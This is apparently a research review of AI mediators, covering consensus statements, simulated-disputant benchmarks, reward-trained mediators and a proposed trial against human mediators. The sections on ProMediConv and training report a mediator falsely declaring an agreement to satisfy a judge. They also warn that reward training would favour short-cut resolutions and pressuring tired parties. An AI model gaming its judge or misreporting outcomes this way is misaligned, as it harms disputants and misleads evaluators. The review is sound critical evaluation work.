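Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares of people in each of the three groups who agree with an answer. An answer with 95%, 90% and 40% support scores 40%, so it ranks below one with 70% support in every group. This scoring also prevents the largest group from outvoting the others. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then merged the best answers into short statements. Local experts and representatives of all sides reviewed these statements, and the participants voted on the result without any AI involved.

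| Statement | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|
| Both peoples have a right to self-determination | 96% |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise the trauma of both sides | 90% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Konya and colleagues estimate that the models did in a few hours what can take months of negotiation over wording. That speed made it practical to run four rounds of dialogue in three languages during a war.

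The study's design and selective reporting limit what the high percentages show. The participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. Konya and colleagues chose to publish only some of the results, including those that showed common ground, so we can't tell how many proposals failed. Five of the ten joint statements were demands to world leaders, which the participants could support without giving anything up.

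Some of the most useful work happened between the dialogues. Israeli Jews had said that justifying the attack of October 7th was unacceptable, and the organisers worried that this would stop people from discussing why it happened. In conversation, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians agreed to distinguish between justifying the attack morally, which was off limits, and explaining its causes, which was allowed. This distinction made the joint dialogue easier.

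### Whether agreed wording resolves anything

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements, so a system that selects for agreement will tend to favour such statements. Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, similarly asks in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* whether the Habermas Machine only helps people find "a linguistic compromise", and notes that Tessler and colleagues never measured whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the system's design overvalues agreement and confines people to private, individual tasks. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

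Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree, which the researchers call "settled disagreement", and use it as a starting point for later proposals. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also leave the live conversation to other systems or human moderators.

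The evidence partly supports their view. Participants changed their answers to separate survey questions, which they wouldn't have done if the machine had only found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. But they answered straight after the exercise, so we don't know whether the changes lasted. Views on Brexit also didn't move, which suggests that the method has the least effect where people are most entrenched.

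An AI can also help before people talk, without writing anything for them to endorse. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants thought through their views with a chatbot before 391 small-group discussions. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard measure of quality than those of people who hadn't reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected alone. People who talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them. The effect was modest, but empathy is one of the things Sætra found missing.

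*Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take people so much time. This could produce statements from far more people, but someone whose AI deliberates for them has less reason to change their mind.

People can endorse a common statement without settling their dispute. The buyer and seller of the jersey could both agree that the listing was confusing and that each of them acted in good faith. That might calm them down, but they would still have to decide who gets the money. Researchers could better test the Habermas Machine as a mediator by giving each group $100 to spend on one side's cause or the other's, making the group's statement binding on how the money is spent, and asking members a month later whether they still think the statement was fair.

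## Multi-turn benchmarks with simulated disputants

Ratings of single messages don't show how the parties would have replied, or whether a clumsy proposal would have led them to reject a good one ten messages later. Testing a mediator over a whole conversation requires disputants who respond to it, but two people can't repeat the same argument afresh for each test.

Since 2025, several research groups have replaced people with simulated disputants, which are language models that play the parties. Researchers can run the same dispute many times, with and without a mediator, or make one party angrier while keeping everything else the same. They can also run thousands of disputes, whereas Hale and Gratch had 164 human sellers. But the results show how language models respond to a mediator, and people may respond differently.

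### How the simulations work

In a typical benchmark, each simulated disputant has private instructions that set its goals, the weight it gives each issue and what it will do if the talks fail. The mediator doesn't see these instructions, and it can speak or stay silent after each message. The researchers also run the same dispute without a mediator as a baseline, so that they credit the mediator only with agreement the parties wouldn't have reached alone.

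The most thorough benchmark of this kind is SoCRATES, which Yun and colleagues released in June 2026. One program searches the web for a well-documented real conflict, and GPT-5.4 turns it into a scenario with invented names. For example, the long fight over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in Manhattan, became a negotiation between a hospital operator that loses $120 million to $150 million a year and the regulator that must approve the closure. The two sides disagree about emergency care, funding for nearby hospitals, protection for staff and who should answer for services the operator cut early. Each issue has three or four options. Those for the last issue include a public apology by the operator's chief executive and a compliance plan with no apology.

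DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, plays every party. Before each message, it writes a thought that neither the mediator nor the other party sees. Its instructions are to pursue its interests without revealing its priorities.

Yun and colleagues wanted disputes that really needed a mediator, so they ran each candidate three times without one and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. They collected 40 disputes, five in each of eight domains, and made 15 versions of each:

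- one general version with nothing changed
- three in which the parties have a conflict style: competing, avoiding or accommodating
- one with a third party
- one with a background five times as long
- three that pair composed and highly reactive parties in different ways
- six that pair American, Chinese and Korean parties in different ways

Each version changes only one thing, so a drop in a mediator's score points to a specific weakness. Testing 40 disputes in 15 versions each takes 600 runs per mediator, or 4,800 for eight mediators.

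### Scoring agreement topic by topic

A long negotiation jumps between topics, and most messages are unrelated to most of them. In SoCRATES, an LLM judge, again DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the finished conversation once for each topic, finds the messages that discuss it, and rates the parties' agreement on that topic from 1 to 5 at each one. The rating then stays the same until the topic comes up again. Yun and colleagues rescale the ratings to 0–1 and average them over the topics to get a consensus score S for every point in the conversation.

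On the project's website, Yun and colleagues show how this works in a dispute between a company and an ousted co-creator of its app. The co-creator wants a share of the company, but the company offers only cash ($140 million) because it is about to raise money from investors. The mediator suggests that the real issue is recognition and asks both sides for their bottom line on equity, cash and a title. The co-creator asks for 3% of the company and $45 million. By turn 25, they have agreed on guaranteed cash and an earnout (a later payment that depends on how the business does), and the agreement rating has risen from 1 to 5.

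The main measure is consensus gain, which compares the final scores of the mediated and unmediated runs:

Consensus gain = 100 × (S_mediated − S_unmediated) / (1 − S_unmediated)

If the parties reach 0.40 alone and 0.60 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.20 of the remaining 0.60, so the gain is 33. A gain of 100 means the parties agreed on everything, and a negative gain means they agreed less than they would have alone.

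The formula gives more weight to losses when the parties would nearly have agreed anyway. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as −17, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 counts as −100. Gains are capped at 100, while losses can reach several hundred, so a few bad cases can greatly lower an average.

Timeliness measures how quickly the mediator reacts when the consensus score falls by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next:

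Timeliness = 100 × (1 − delay / 10)

The delay is the number of turns until the mediator speaks. A mediator that waits two turns scores 80, and one that waits ten scores 0, so a mediator that spoke constantly would score very well.

Effectiveness measures what follows each message. It takes the change in consensus from just before the message to five turns after it, as a share of the remaining gap:

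Effectiveness = 100 × (S_after − S_before) / (1 − S_before)

For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 gives a score of 25. The measure includes no comparison with unmediated disputes, so the mediator also gets credit for agreement that would have developed without it.

### How the eight mediators did

The table shows how often each model spoke, its timeliness and its consensus gain. The last column gives the median of three runs on the general version of the disputes.

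| Mediator | Share of turns on which it spoke | Timeliness | Gain, all versions | Gain, general version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 34.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 33.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 21.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 20.4 | 35.4 |
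| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 15.7 | 40.3 |

On average, the parties ended closer to agreement with each of the eight models than with no mediator. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and reacted fastest but had the lowest overall gains, so interrupting quickly is not enough.

Yun and colleagues conclude that even the strongest mediator closes only about a third of the gap, but they tested mostly small or open models, so this is a poor estimate of what AI can do. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, are cheap versions of larger systems. The researchers used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios, but not to mediate. The project's leaderboard lists only the eight models they tested, so we don't know how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

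The scores also can't show whether AI mediates better than people, because no human mediated these disputes, and a professional might score 70 or 20. It is also unclear whether 100 is the right target. The scenarios are supposed to be resolvable, but some of the 40 may have no deal that both sides should prefer to walking away, and a good mediator would let those end without an agreement.

The average gain was highest in transactional disputes, such as those between buyers and sellers (41.3), and lowest in disputes within organisations (16.6). Healthcare disputes (35.6) were near the top and legal disputes (19.0) near the bottom. The jersey dispute in the live experiments is transactional, so those experiments may have tested AI on one of the easier types of dispute. But each domain contains only five disputes. Qwen3-30B, which had the worst overall score, had the best score of any model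 in healthcare (48.6) and did slightly worse than no mediator in transactional disputes (−7.9). These results are more likely due to a few unusual scenarios than to a particular skill at healthcare disputes.

Difficult parties lowered the scores much more than the choice of model did. Mediators scored 18.9 to 64.1 points lower with competing parties than in the general version, and 13.8 to 66.8 points lower with accommodating parties. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop in both cases. Both of its drops were larger than its score in the general version, so it apparently left these parties with less agreement than they would have reached alone. Every mediator also did worse when both parties were highly reactive.

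Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, are surprisingly hard to help, and the formula may be the reason. They probably come close to agreement on their own, which leaves a tiny gap, so any small loss counts as a huge one.

Scores on the general version may also be too high. Yun and colleagues chose the 40 disputes because three unmediated runs had failed, and they seem to have used these same runs as the baseline for the general version. A dispute that settles without a mediator 30% of the time still fails three times in a row about a third of the time. If such a dispute got into the benchmark, a fresh run would often look better than the baseline even with a useless mediator. The other 14 versions have new baselines that weren't selected for failure, which could explain some of the drop from the general version.

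Culture had the smallest effect, but scores fell steadily as the parties' profiles moved away from American norms. The profiles were based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, and all the parties spoke English. The result therefore shows how mediators handle one model's simulation of a Korean or Chinese negotiator.

The best time for the mediator to speak also varied. Early messages, sent before anyone had hardened their position, helped most when the parties were reactive or had strong conflict styles. Later messages helped more when there were three parties or a long history, probably because there was more to summarise.

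### When mediation lowers agreement

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found that mediators can do harm even when their messages look good. It used six training exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, each of which usually takes students two to three hours. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate the price of a new medicine. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties.

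GPT-4.1 mediated in two ways. The generic mediator had simple instructions about when and how to step in. The social mediator first looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures, then drafted three strategies and used the most promising. Liu and colleagues measured consensus change as average agreement over the last ten turns minus average agreement over the first ten. Each figure in the table is an average of 30 conversations.

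| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| None specified | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

With competing parties, which Liu and colleagues call the hard setting, the generic mediator made almost no difference and the social mediator added nearly four points. When no style was specified, neither mediator helped. With avoiding parties, both did worse than no mediator, and the more sophisticated social mediator did worst. These differences are small for 30 conversations across six scenarios, so some may be due to chance.

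Parties who avoid conflict settle the easy topics and sidestep the rest. A mediator who raises a topic they are avoiding will lower their agreement, at least for a while, and these conversations had a fixed number of turns in which agreement could recover. Whether this counts as harm depends on the topic. If two flatmates agree about everything else but never mention the unpaid rent, a good mediator would still bring it up. But if the parties are putting off a minor issue until they trust each other more, the mediator should not raise it. Consensus change doesn't show whether the mediator was right to raise the topic.

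Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate each of the mediator's messages from 1 to 5 for how well it dealt with the problem. They compared each rating with how much the trend in agreement changed from the five turns before the message to the five turns after it. The correlation was 0.01 (p = .89), so higher-rated messages did not improve the trend more than the others.

They suggest that entrenched parties may reject even excellent proposals, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring out a disagreement before anyone can resolve it. Simpler explanations are also possible. The mediators' average ratings were all above 4, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and a trend over five turns is a noisy measure. The finding is still a reason for caution about the blind ratings described earlier, because those raters also judged messages by how good they looked.

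GPT-4.1's ratings may also have been biased towards its own writing. Liu and colleagues compared three models as mediators on one scenario. GPT-4.1 rated its own mediation 4.84, o4-mini's 3.87 and Claude Sonnet 4's 3.79, but o4-mini's produced the largest change in consensus.

### Parties who behave as instructed

Chen and colleagues mostly varied the parties rather than the mediator. Their system, AgentMediation, simulated more than 14,000 mediations of 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator hears both sides, receives the established facts, proposes a solution and then leads up to five rounds of bargaining. A mediation succeeds only if every party accepts the final proposal. The table shows the results when all parties had the same conflict style. Satisfaction and litigation risk are scored from 0 to 100.

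| Parties' style | Success | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 82% | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 64.0 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 25.5 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 16.8 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 19.3 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 19.0 |

Changing one instruction to the parties lowered the success rate from 99% to 11%. A developer could therefore make almost any mediator look very effective or useless by choosing the parties it mediates between.

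Accommodating parties nearly always settled but were less satisfied than compromising ones. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain unhappy. A settlement rate of 97% could therefore hide a lot of resentment. The evidence for surface-level consensus is weak here, though, because the satisfaction scores differ by only about five points and are the least reliable of the measures.

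Chen and colleagues treat such patterns as a sign that the simulation captures real social behaviour, because the patterns match established theories in social psychology. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, since language models are trained on text about those theories, and an agent instructed to put its own interests first will naturally refuse more deals. To check the patterns, researchers would have to compare them with real mediations, which are mostly confidential.

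The study also tested the mediator's knowledge of the law, which is easier to check. DeepSeek-V3, the main model, identified only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the same disputes, and 36% when it had access to a legal search tool. This is a serious limitation for an evaluative mediator, who tells the parties what a court would probably do.

### Measuring how the parties change

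A settlement rate gives the same credit for a grudging yes as for a real change of mind. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, tried to measure the difference. They collected 972 Chinese cases from 15 published books on mediation and had language models turn them into dialogues. A model then sorts each thing a party says into one of four states:

1. denies any responsibility
2. admits some facts but won't take full responsibility
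3. accepts mediation and argues about the details
4. accepts the settlement

For each dispute, the score is the average movement of the parties:

Change = (1/P) × Σ (final state − first state)

P is the number of parties. If one party moves from 1 to 4 and another from 2 to 3, the score is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Wei and colleagues average this score over all disputes and call the result the Mean Attribute Difference.

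The paper illustrates this with a dispute over a cat bite. Two cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, and when she kicked them, they bit her. In one simulated mediation, the cats' owner, Mr Li, agreed to pay part of her medical costs and she accepted. In another, he said he would take only partial responsibility and she said she needed her costs covered fairly. The mediator, ChatGPT, then announced that they had "both agreed to compromise" and ended the session. The judge counted both disputes as fully resolved, but the parties' average change was 3.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

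The measure therefore detected a failure that the judge had missed. But it always counts movement towards acceptance as progress, even when a party is right not to accept. Suppose a tenant correctly denies causing any damage. A mediator who got the tenant to admit fault and pay would earn the maximum score of 3, while one who helped prove the tenant's innocence might earn nothing for the tenant's side.

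*CC-Mediation* has a similar measure for quarrels between people from different cultures. It places a speaker on a six-stage scale, from not noticing cultural differences (0) to being comfortable in several cultures (5), and averages the speaker's progress over the rest of the conversation. Someone who moves up two stages halfway through and stays there scores 1. The current models tested scored 1.3 at most. This is a sensible way to measure whether a change lasts, at least within a conversation. But the aim is to move one speaker towards a view that the researchers consider more mature, which is closer to persuasion than to mediation.

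### Training a mediator on agreement

Benchmarks can also be used to train mediators, since simulated disputes are inexpensive to run and produce a score. Wei and colleagues used their benchmark to train ProMediAgent, a mediator with two parts. A small model chooses one of 11 strategies, such as appealing to the law, praising a party or asking one side to see the other's perspective. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes the message.

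The small model first learned to imitate the strategies in the published cases, then practised on simulated disputes. After each of the mediator's messages, an LLM judge answered whether the dispute had got worse, stayed the same, improved or reached a resolution, and the program converted the answer into a reward r. The training method, REINFORCE, gives each choice of strategy credit for everything that follows it:

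G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount γ is 0.999, so a reward ten turns later keeps 99% of its value. Strategies with a high total G become more likely in similar future situations.

| Mediator | Disputes resolved | Average change in the parties |
|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent before training | 69% | 0.80 |
| After imitating the cases | 77% | 0.97 |
| After practice with rewards | 91% | 0.99 |
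| Qwen2.5-7B with AI feedback in its prompt, no training | 77% | 1.09 |

Training raised the success rate by 14 percentage points but barely changed the parties' positions. An untrained model changed their positions more, though it settled far fewer disputes. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which contained no direct information about the parties' states. The success rate also favors the trained model, because the judge that supplied the training rewards also decided which test disputes counted as resolved.

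They warn that mediators can exploit such a judge through a "short-cut resolution", a superficial agreement reached before dealing with everyone's claims. In the cat dispute, ChatGPT hadn't been trained on this reward, so that example shows only that a mediator can fool the judge. Training would make the problem worse, because a mediator that happened to announce an agreement early would get full reward and learn to do it again.

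Even a judge that never made this mistake would reward a mediator for wearing people down if the score depended only on whether they reached agreement. Suppose a mediator settles 70 out of 100 disputes over deposits when it examines the evidence carefully, and 85 when it pressures whichever side sounds more tired. Because the reward ignores the terms of the settlement, training would favour pressuring the tired side, and the developer would see only a rising success rate.

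### Whether the judges can be trusted

All these results depend on language models' ratings of how far the parties in a conversation agree. To check the ratings in their study, Yun and colleagues had people rate 1,844 short exchanges from 144 mediated disputes. The table shows how well the ratings from three kinds of rater correlated with the reference ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

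| Rater | Throughout the conversation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SoCRATES's judge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ProMediate's judge | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Crowd workers | 0.33 | 0.53 |

This large difference casts some doubt on ProMediate's results. However, the reference ratings, which Yun and colleagues describe as expert judgments, came from two graduate students who weren't professional negotiators, supervised by a researcher with training in negotiation and diplomacy. The students also had to keep a topic's previous score whenever an exchange didn't mention it. SoCRATES's judge follows the same rule, while ProMediate's rescores every topic at every turn, so some of the difference comes from the instructions.

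Liu and colleagues had got better results in their own checks. Their annotators agreed with the judge 91% of the time about which of two exchanges showed more consensus. Comparing two exchanges is easier than tracking agreement through a whole negotiation, which probably explains much of the difference. The annotators also found that 11% of the attitudes the judge attributed to the parties were wrong, and most of those were made up.

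When Qwen3-235B replaced the original judge model in SoCRATES, the average consensus gain changed only from 25.9 to 26.5, and the mediators' ranking stayed fairly similar. Timeliness rankings changed much more because the two judges' ratings often differed on when consensus had fallen.

Judges do worse at assessing feelings. Chen and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three legal experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk of litigation, 0.52 for consensus and only 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed no better with one another about satisfaction (0.34), so a better model might not help much. Asking people may be the only reliable way to find out whether they are satisfied, and a simulated party's answer is little evidence of what a real person would say.

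### Whether simulated disputants behave like people

Some checks on simulated disputants test only whether they follow instructions. In SoCRATES, crowd workers read pairs of conversations and picked the one in which a party was more reactive. They picked the conversation with the higher reactivity setting 87.2% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the party, and 70.4% of the time when Qwen3-30B did. Liu and colleagues had annotators rate how natural their conversations sounded, and the average was 4.35 out of 5. A simulated disputant could pass both tests and still respond to a mediator quite differently from someone who has lost money.

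*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models more directly. It uses 248 of the jersey disputes between two people from the KODIS collection, and 250 more from each of four models, with the model playing both sides. The models' personalities and priorities followed the same distributions as the human players'.

| Who played both sides | Average rounds | Walked away | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
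|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

A mediator who prevented every impasse would appear useless in a test where Claude played the parties, because Claude never walked away, but would appear to save half of all disputes if Gemini played them. Neither result would be close to the mediator's effect on disputes between people.

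The simulated parties were angrier than people as well. On a measure of anger over the whole conversation, people averaged 0.29, GPT-4.1 about 0.47 and Claude about 0.65. Claude was the angriest of the four and the only one that always settled, an unusual combination in a person. But its mix of threats, appeals to rules and concessions was the closest of the four to people's, so a model can be realistic in one respect and very unrealistic in another. People also varied more in how their anger rose and fell, so a mediator tested on models encounters a narrower range of anger patterns.

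Kwon and colleagues also noticed that some models negotiated in ways that didn't match the priorities in their instructions. The hardest part of a mediator's job is inferring what a party cares about, and a mediator can't do that if the party's behaviour doesn't reflect it. A low score may therefore result from a flaw in the simulated disputant.

These four models were already old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more realistic. But *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (February 2026), which also compares human disputes with simulated ones, said that the behaviour of language models in emotionally charged settings had not yet been rigorously validated. Nobody has compared the disputants in SoCRATES with people in this way. Yun and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-235B as the disputants for three of the mediators. The scores shifted, but the mediators kept similar strengths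 and weaknesses. This shows that the results don't depend on one model, though both models could share the same unrealistic habits.

A benchmark with unrealistic parties could still be useful if the mediators that did best in simulation also did best with people, but none of these studies tested that.

### What a consensus score leaves out

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure the parties' satisfaction, the fairness of the process, or whether mediation repaired trust and calmed emotions. It also doesn't measure the value of the deal. In the earlier example of a buyer who wants a refund and a seller who wants a bad review removed, meeting halfway was worth 100 points in total and trading the two issues was worth 150. If both sides accept, either deal gets a perfect consensus score, as does one in which the buyer gets everything and the seller nothing.

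The dispute over the app shows how this could matter. After the co-creator asked for 3% of the company and $45 million, the mediator called this a concrete package and asked the company to respond to it. The company might fairly object that the mediator had made one side's demand the starting point. The parties eventually settled on cash and an earnout. The rating of 5 would be the same whether or not the co-creator did well by giving up the equity.

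SoCRATES and ProMediate also don't let the mediator meet one party in private, so they can't test whether it keeps a secret or whether it tells each side something different.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. The parties in SoCRATES already have private weights for each topic, but the consensus score ignores them and counts every topic equally. If the designers also gave each party a value for every option and for walking away, they could calculate what each side gained from a settlement. A mediator that talked a party into a deal worse than walking away would then lose points.

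## How a trial against professional mediators would work

Researchers have so far compared AI with professional mediators only in private talks that prepare one party for a negotiation, as Bergen and Kraus did. A trial of whole mediations could build on decades of research in courts, where judges send cases to mediation and officials record the results. That research shows what an AI would have to match, and how hard it is to measure what mediators achieve, even when they are human.

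### How well human mediators do

Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed 37 studies of mediation in trial courts.

| | Small claims | Larger civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 10 | 27 |
| Settlement rate in most studies | 47–78% | 27–63% |
| Compliance with the agreement | 62–90% | generally 90% or more |
| Studies that assigned cases at random | 1 | 4 |

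Most small claims mediators were volunteers, and some had no legal background, so not all of these results are for professionals. In larger cases, most mediators were lawyers with long litigation experience. Their settlement rates were lower, probably because the disputes were harder.

Newer figures are similar. According to the Mediation and Conflict Resolution Office's *Alternative Dispute Resolution Data Summary* for Maryland's courts in fiscal year 2024, 47% of sessions held on the day of a District Court trial ended in full agreement. In civil cases in the higher circuit courts, the rate was 34% in person and 39% online. Both figures include settlement conferences as well as mediation.

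Many cases settle without a mediator, so these rates don't show what the mediators added. Eight of the studies of larger cases in Wissler's review compared settlement with and without mediation. Four found somewhat more settlements or fewer trials with mediation, and the other four found no difference. Three of the four studies that assigned cases at random found an effect, so the evidence for mediation is stronger than the even split suggests. But the effects seem small. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, which pools earlier studies, gives average effect sizes of 0.11 for settlement, 0.14 for perceived fairness and 0.16 for compliance.

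Mediated agreements also seem to last. The Maryland Judiciary's *Impact of ADR on responsibility, empowerment, and resolution* surveyed people who had used mediation or a settlement conference, then people in similar cases who were offered neither because the researchers had suspended the programme. The predicted chance of returning to court for enforcement within a year was 21% after a mediated agreement and 46% after a verdict. People who manage to agree may be more likely to pay what they owe anyway, so mediation may not have caused the whole difference.

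Satisfaction is harder to interpret. In Maryland's District Court, 87% of parties who attended in person and 89% of those who attended online said they were satisfied. But Resolution Systems Institute's *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases*, a summary of Wissler's research in nine Ohio courts, reports that 72% of parties thought the process was fair and only about half were satisfied with it. Maryland's figures also depend on who filled in the survey. In the state's circuit court civil programme, only 27 people answered the satisfaction question in a year with about 3,800 sessions.

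### How much mediators differ

The largest study of individual mediators comes from the used-car trade. When a car fails to reach the seller's reserve price at a wholesale auction, an employee of the auction house phones the seller and the highest bidder in turn to negotiate a price. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analysed 78,950 of these negotiations, handled by 119 mediators. A mediator at the 75th percentile was 22% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. The better mediators got people to agree sooner and, if anything, were quicker to let hopeless negotiations end. They had little effect on the price, so they don't seem to have closed more deals by favouring one side.

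In Kenya, courts can refer civil cases to a pool of more than 2,000 mediators. Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, estimated each mediator's skill from past cases, after adjusting for case type, court and period. A mediator one standard deviation above average raised the chance of agreement by about 11 percentage points.

A randomised test was less clear. The World Bank's *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results* reports that Kenyan courts randomly assigned new cases to mediators with above-average or below-average records. Both groups had similar agreement rates, but the above-average mediators closed cases 15% faster. Deeb (2023) registered the trial in advance as *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases*, planning for at least 300 cases. A trial of 300 would reliably detect a gap in agreement rates only if it were about 16 percentage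 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

This makes it hard to test the claim that AI is better than the best professionals. *Inside the Caucus* is a study of notes kept by a mediator who settled over 94% of more than 400 employment disputes. But we can't tell how much of this was due to skill and how much to having clients who wanted to settle. A trial that draws its mediators at random from a court's list can only support a claim about typical professionals on that list.

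### Arms and assignment

Each dispute whose parties both consent would go at random to one of four groups, which researchers call arms:

- no mediator, with the parties negotiating alone and keeping their court date
- a professional mediator
- an AI mediator
- a professional who sees the AI's suggestions and decides which to use

Researchers should keep every dispute in its assigned arm when they analyse the results, even if a party refuses to take part after learning who the mediator is. Suppose the angriest fifth of the parties walk out on learning that the mediator is an AI. If the researchers dropped those disputes, the AI would be left with the calmer ones and would look better than it was. Some of the court studies in Wissler's review had this weakness, because they chose eligible cases at random but then let parties or judges decide which ones went to mediation.

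Keeping AI out of the other arms will be difficult. Lawyers told Law360 (*How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*) that clients now consult AI so often during settlement talks that they form unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers. Banning AI in those arms would make the trial unrealistic. It would be better to ask everyone what AI they used, and to call the first arm "no mediator" instead of "no AI".

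The arms can also affect each other through the mediators' workload. If an AI takes a quarter of a court's cases, the court's professional mediators have more time for the rest and may do better than usual. Kenya's mediators often work in several courts, so in its next trial the World Bank team groups courts that share mediators and assigns whole groups at random. This prevents most of the spillover but requires many more cases.

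The AI's developer should also keep the model and its instructions unchanged throughout the trial. Otherwise the results would be an average across different versions of the mediator, some no longer in use.

### Format, blinding and real stakes

Professionals usually talk to the parties, while most AI mediators have worked by text. A trial that makes everyone type would isolate the quality of the messages, but the professionals couldn't use tone of voice or body language. A trial meant to test whether AI is better than a professional should let the professionals work as they normally do. Format may matter a lot. In Maryland's family cases, 52% of in-person sessions ended in full agreement, compared with 34% of online sessions, although the courts didn't assign the format at random.

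Parties who meet a mediator in person know that the mediator is human. In text-based trials, researchers can hide whether the mediator is a person or an AI, but an AI's speed reveals it. Hale and Gratch kept sellers who were about to meet only AIs in a waiting room for about five minutes, so that the length of the wait wouldn't reveal that no other people were involved. Hiding the mediator's identity lets researchers test the messages alone, so the trial could hide it in role plays, with the participants' advance permission, and disclose it in real disputes.

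The people who assess the results can remain blind in either case. A lawyer can judge whether an agreement is reasonable from the evidence and the signed terms, without knowing who mediated.

Both parties should be people with a real dispute. Small claims are a good place to start because the sums are small enough to limit the damage from a bad settlement but large enough for people to care about. In the programmes Wissler reviewed, the upper limit on claims ranged from $800 to $5,000, most people had no lawyer, and a typical session lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

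### Outcomes that pressure can't improve

Deeb's registration in Kenya is a good model in that it specified the main outcome before the results came in. But that outcome was only whether the case ended in agreement.

A better main outcome would be the share of all assigned disputes that end in an agreement both sides have kept six months later and would sign again. In the previous section's example, a mediator settled 85 out of 100 disputes by pressuring tired parties and 70 out of 100 by examining the evidence. If 60 of the 85 agreements and 63 of the 70 met this standard, examining the evidence would score higher, at 63% compared with 60%.

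The trial also needs to measure what each side gained. Before assignment, the parties could tell the researchers in confidence how much each issue matters to them and the least they would accept. If their limits leave no room for a deal, the researchers should count an impasse separately from those where a deal was possible. People often misjudge their chances in court, so a panel of lawyers could also estimate what a judge would have awarded.

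For example, suppose the panel expects a tenant to win $1,200 of a deposit, and going to court would cost each side $200. The tenant would end up with $1,000, and the landlord would lose $1,400. A settlement of $700 saves the two of them $400 in costs, but leaves the tenant $300 worse off and the landlord $700 better off. Adding the two results together would hide the tenant's loss. Wissler's review suggests that human mediation can also produce such results. In two of the four small claims studies that compared mediated agreements with judges' decisions, plaintiffs got a smaller share of their claim through mediation.

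Researchers should report results for the weaker party separately, and decide who that is before assigning cases. It might be the side without a lawyer, or the tenant who faces a landlord with hundreds of similar cases. Swapping the parties' names in identical disputes can test for partiality, but it can't show what weaker parties end up with. In *But Is It Good*, Welsh (2021) questions whether courts know enough about the results of their own programmes to detect systemic patterns, so a trial could also provide evidence about human mediators.

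The trial could measure perceived fairness with the Subjective Value Inventory and direct questions about pressure. A general satisfaction question leaves little room to detect an improvement when almost 90% of people are already satisfied. In Wissler's Ohio research, people felt more pressured when the mediator recommended a particular settlement, and they were less likely to think the process was fair. They didn't feel more pressured when the mediator evaluated the merits of the case. Asking about pressure would be important because AI mediators have tended to propose terms often.

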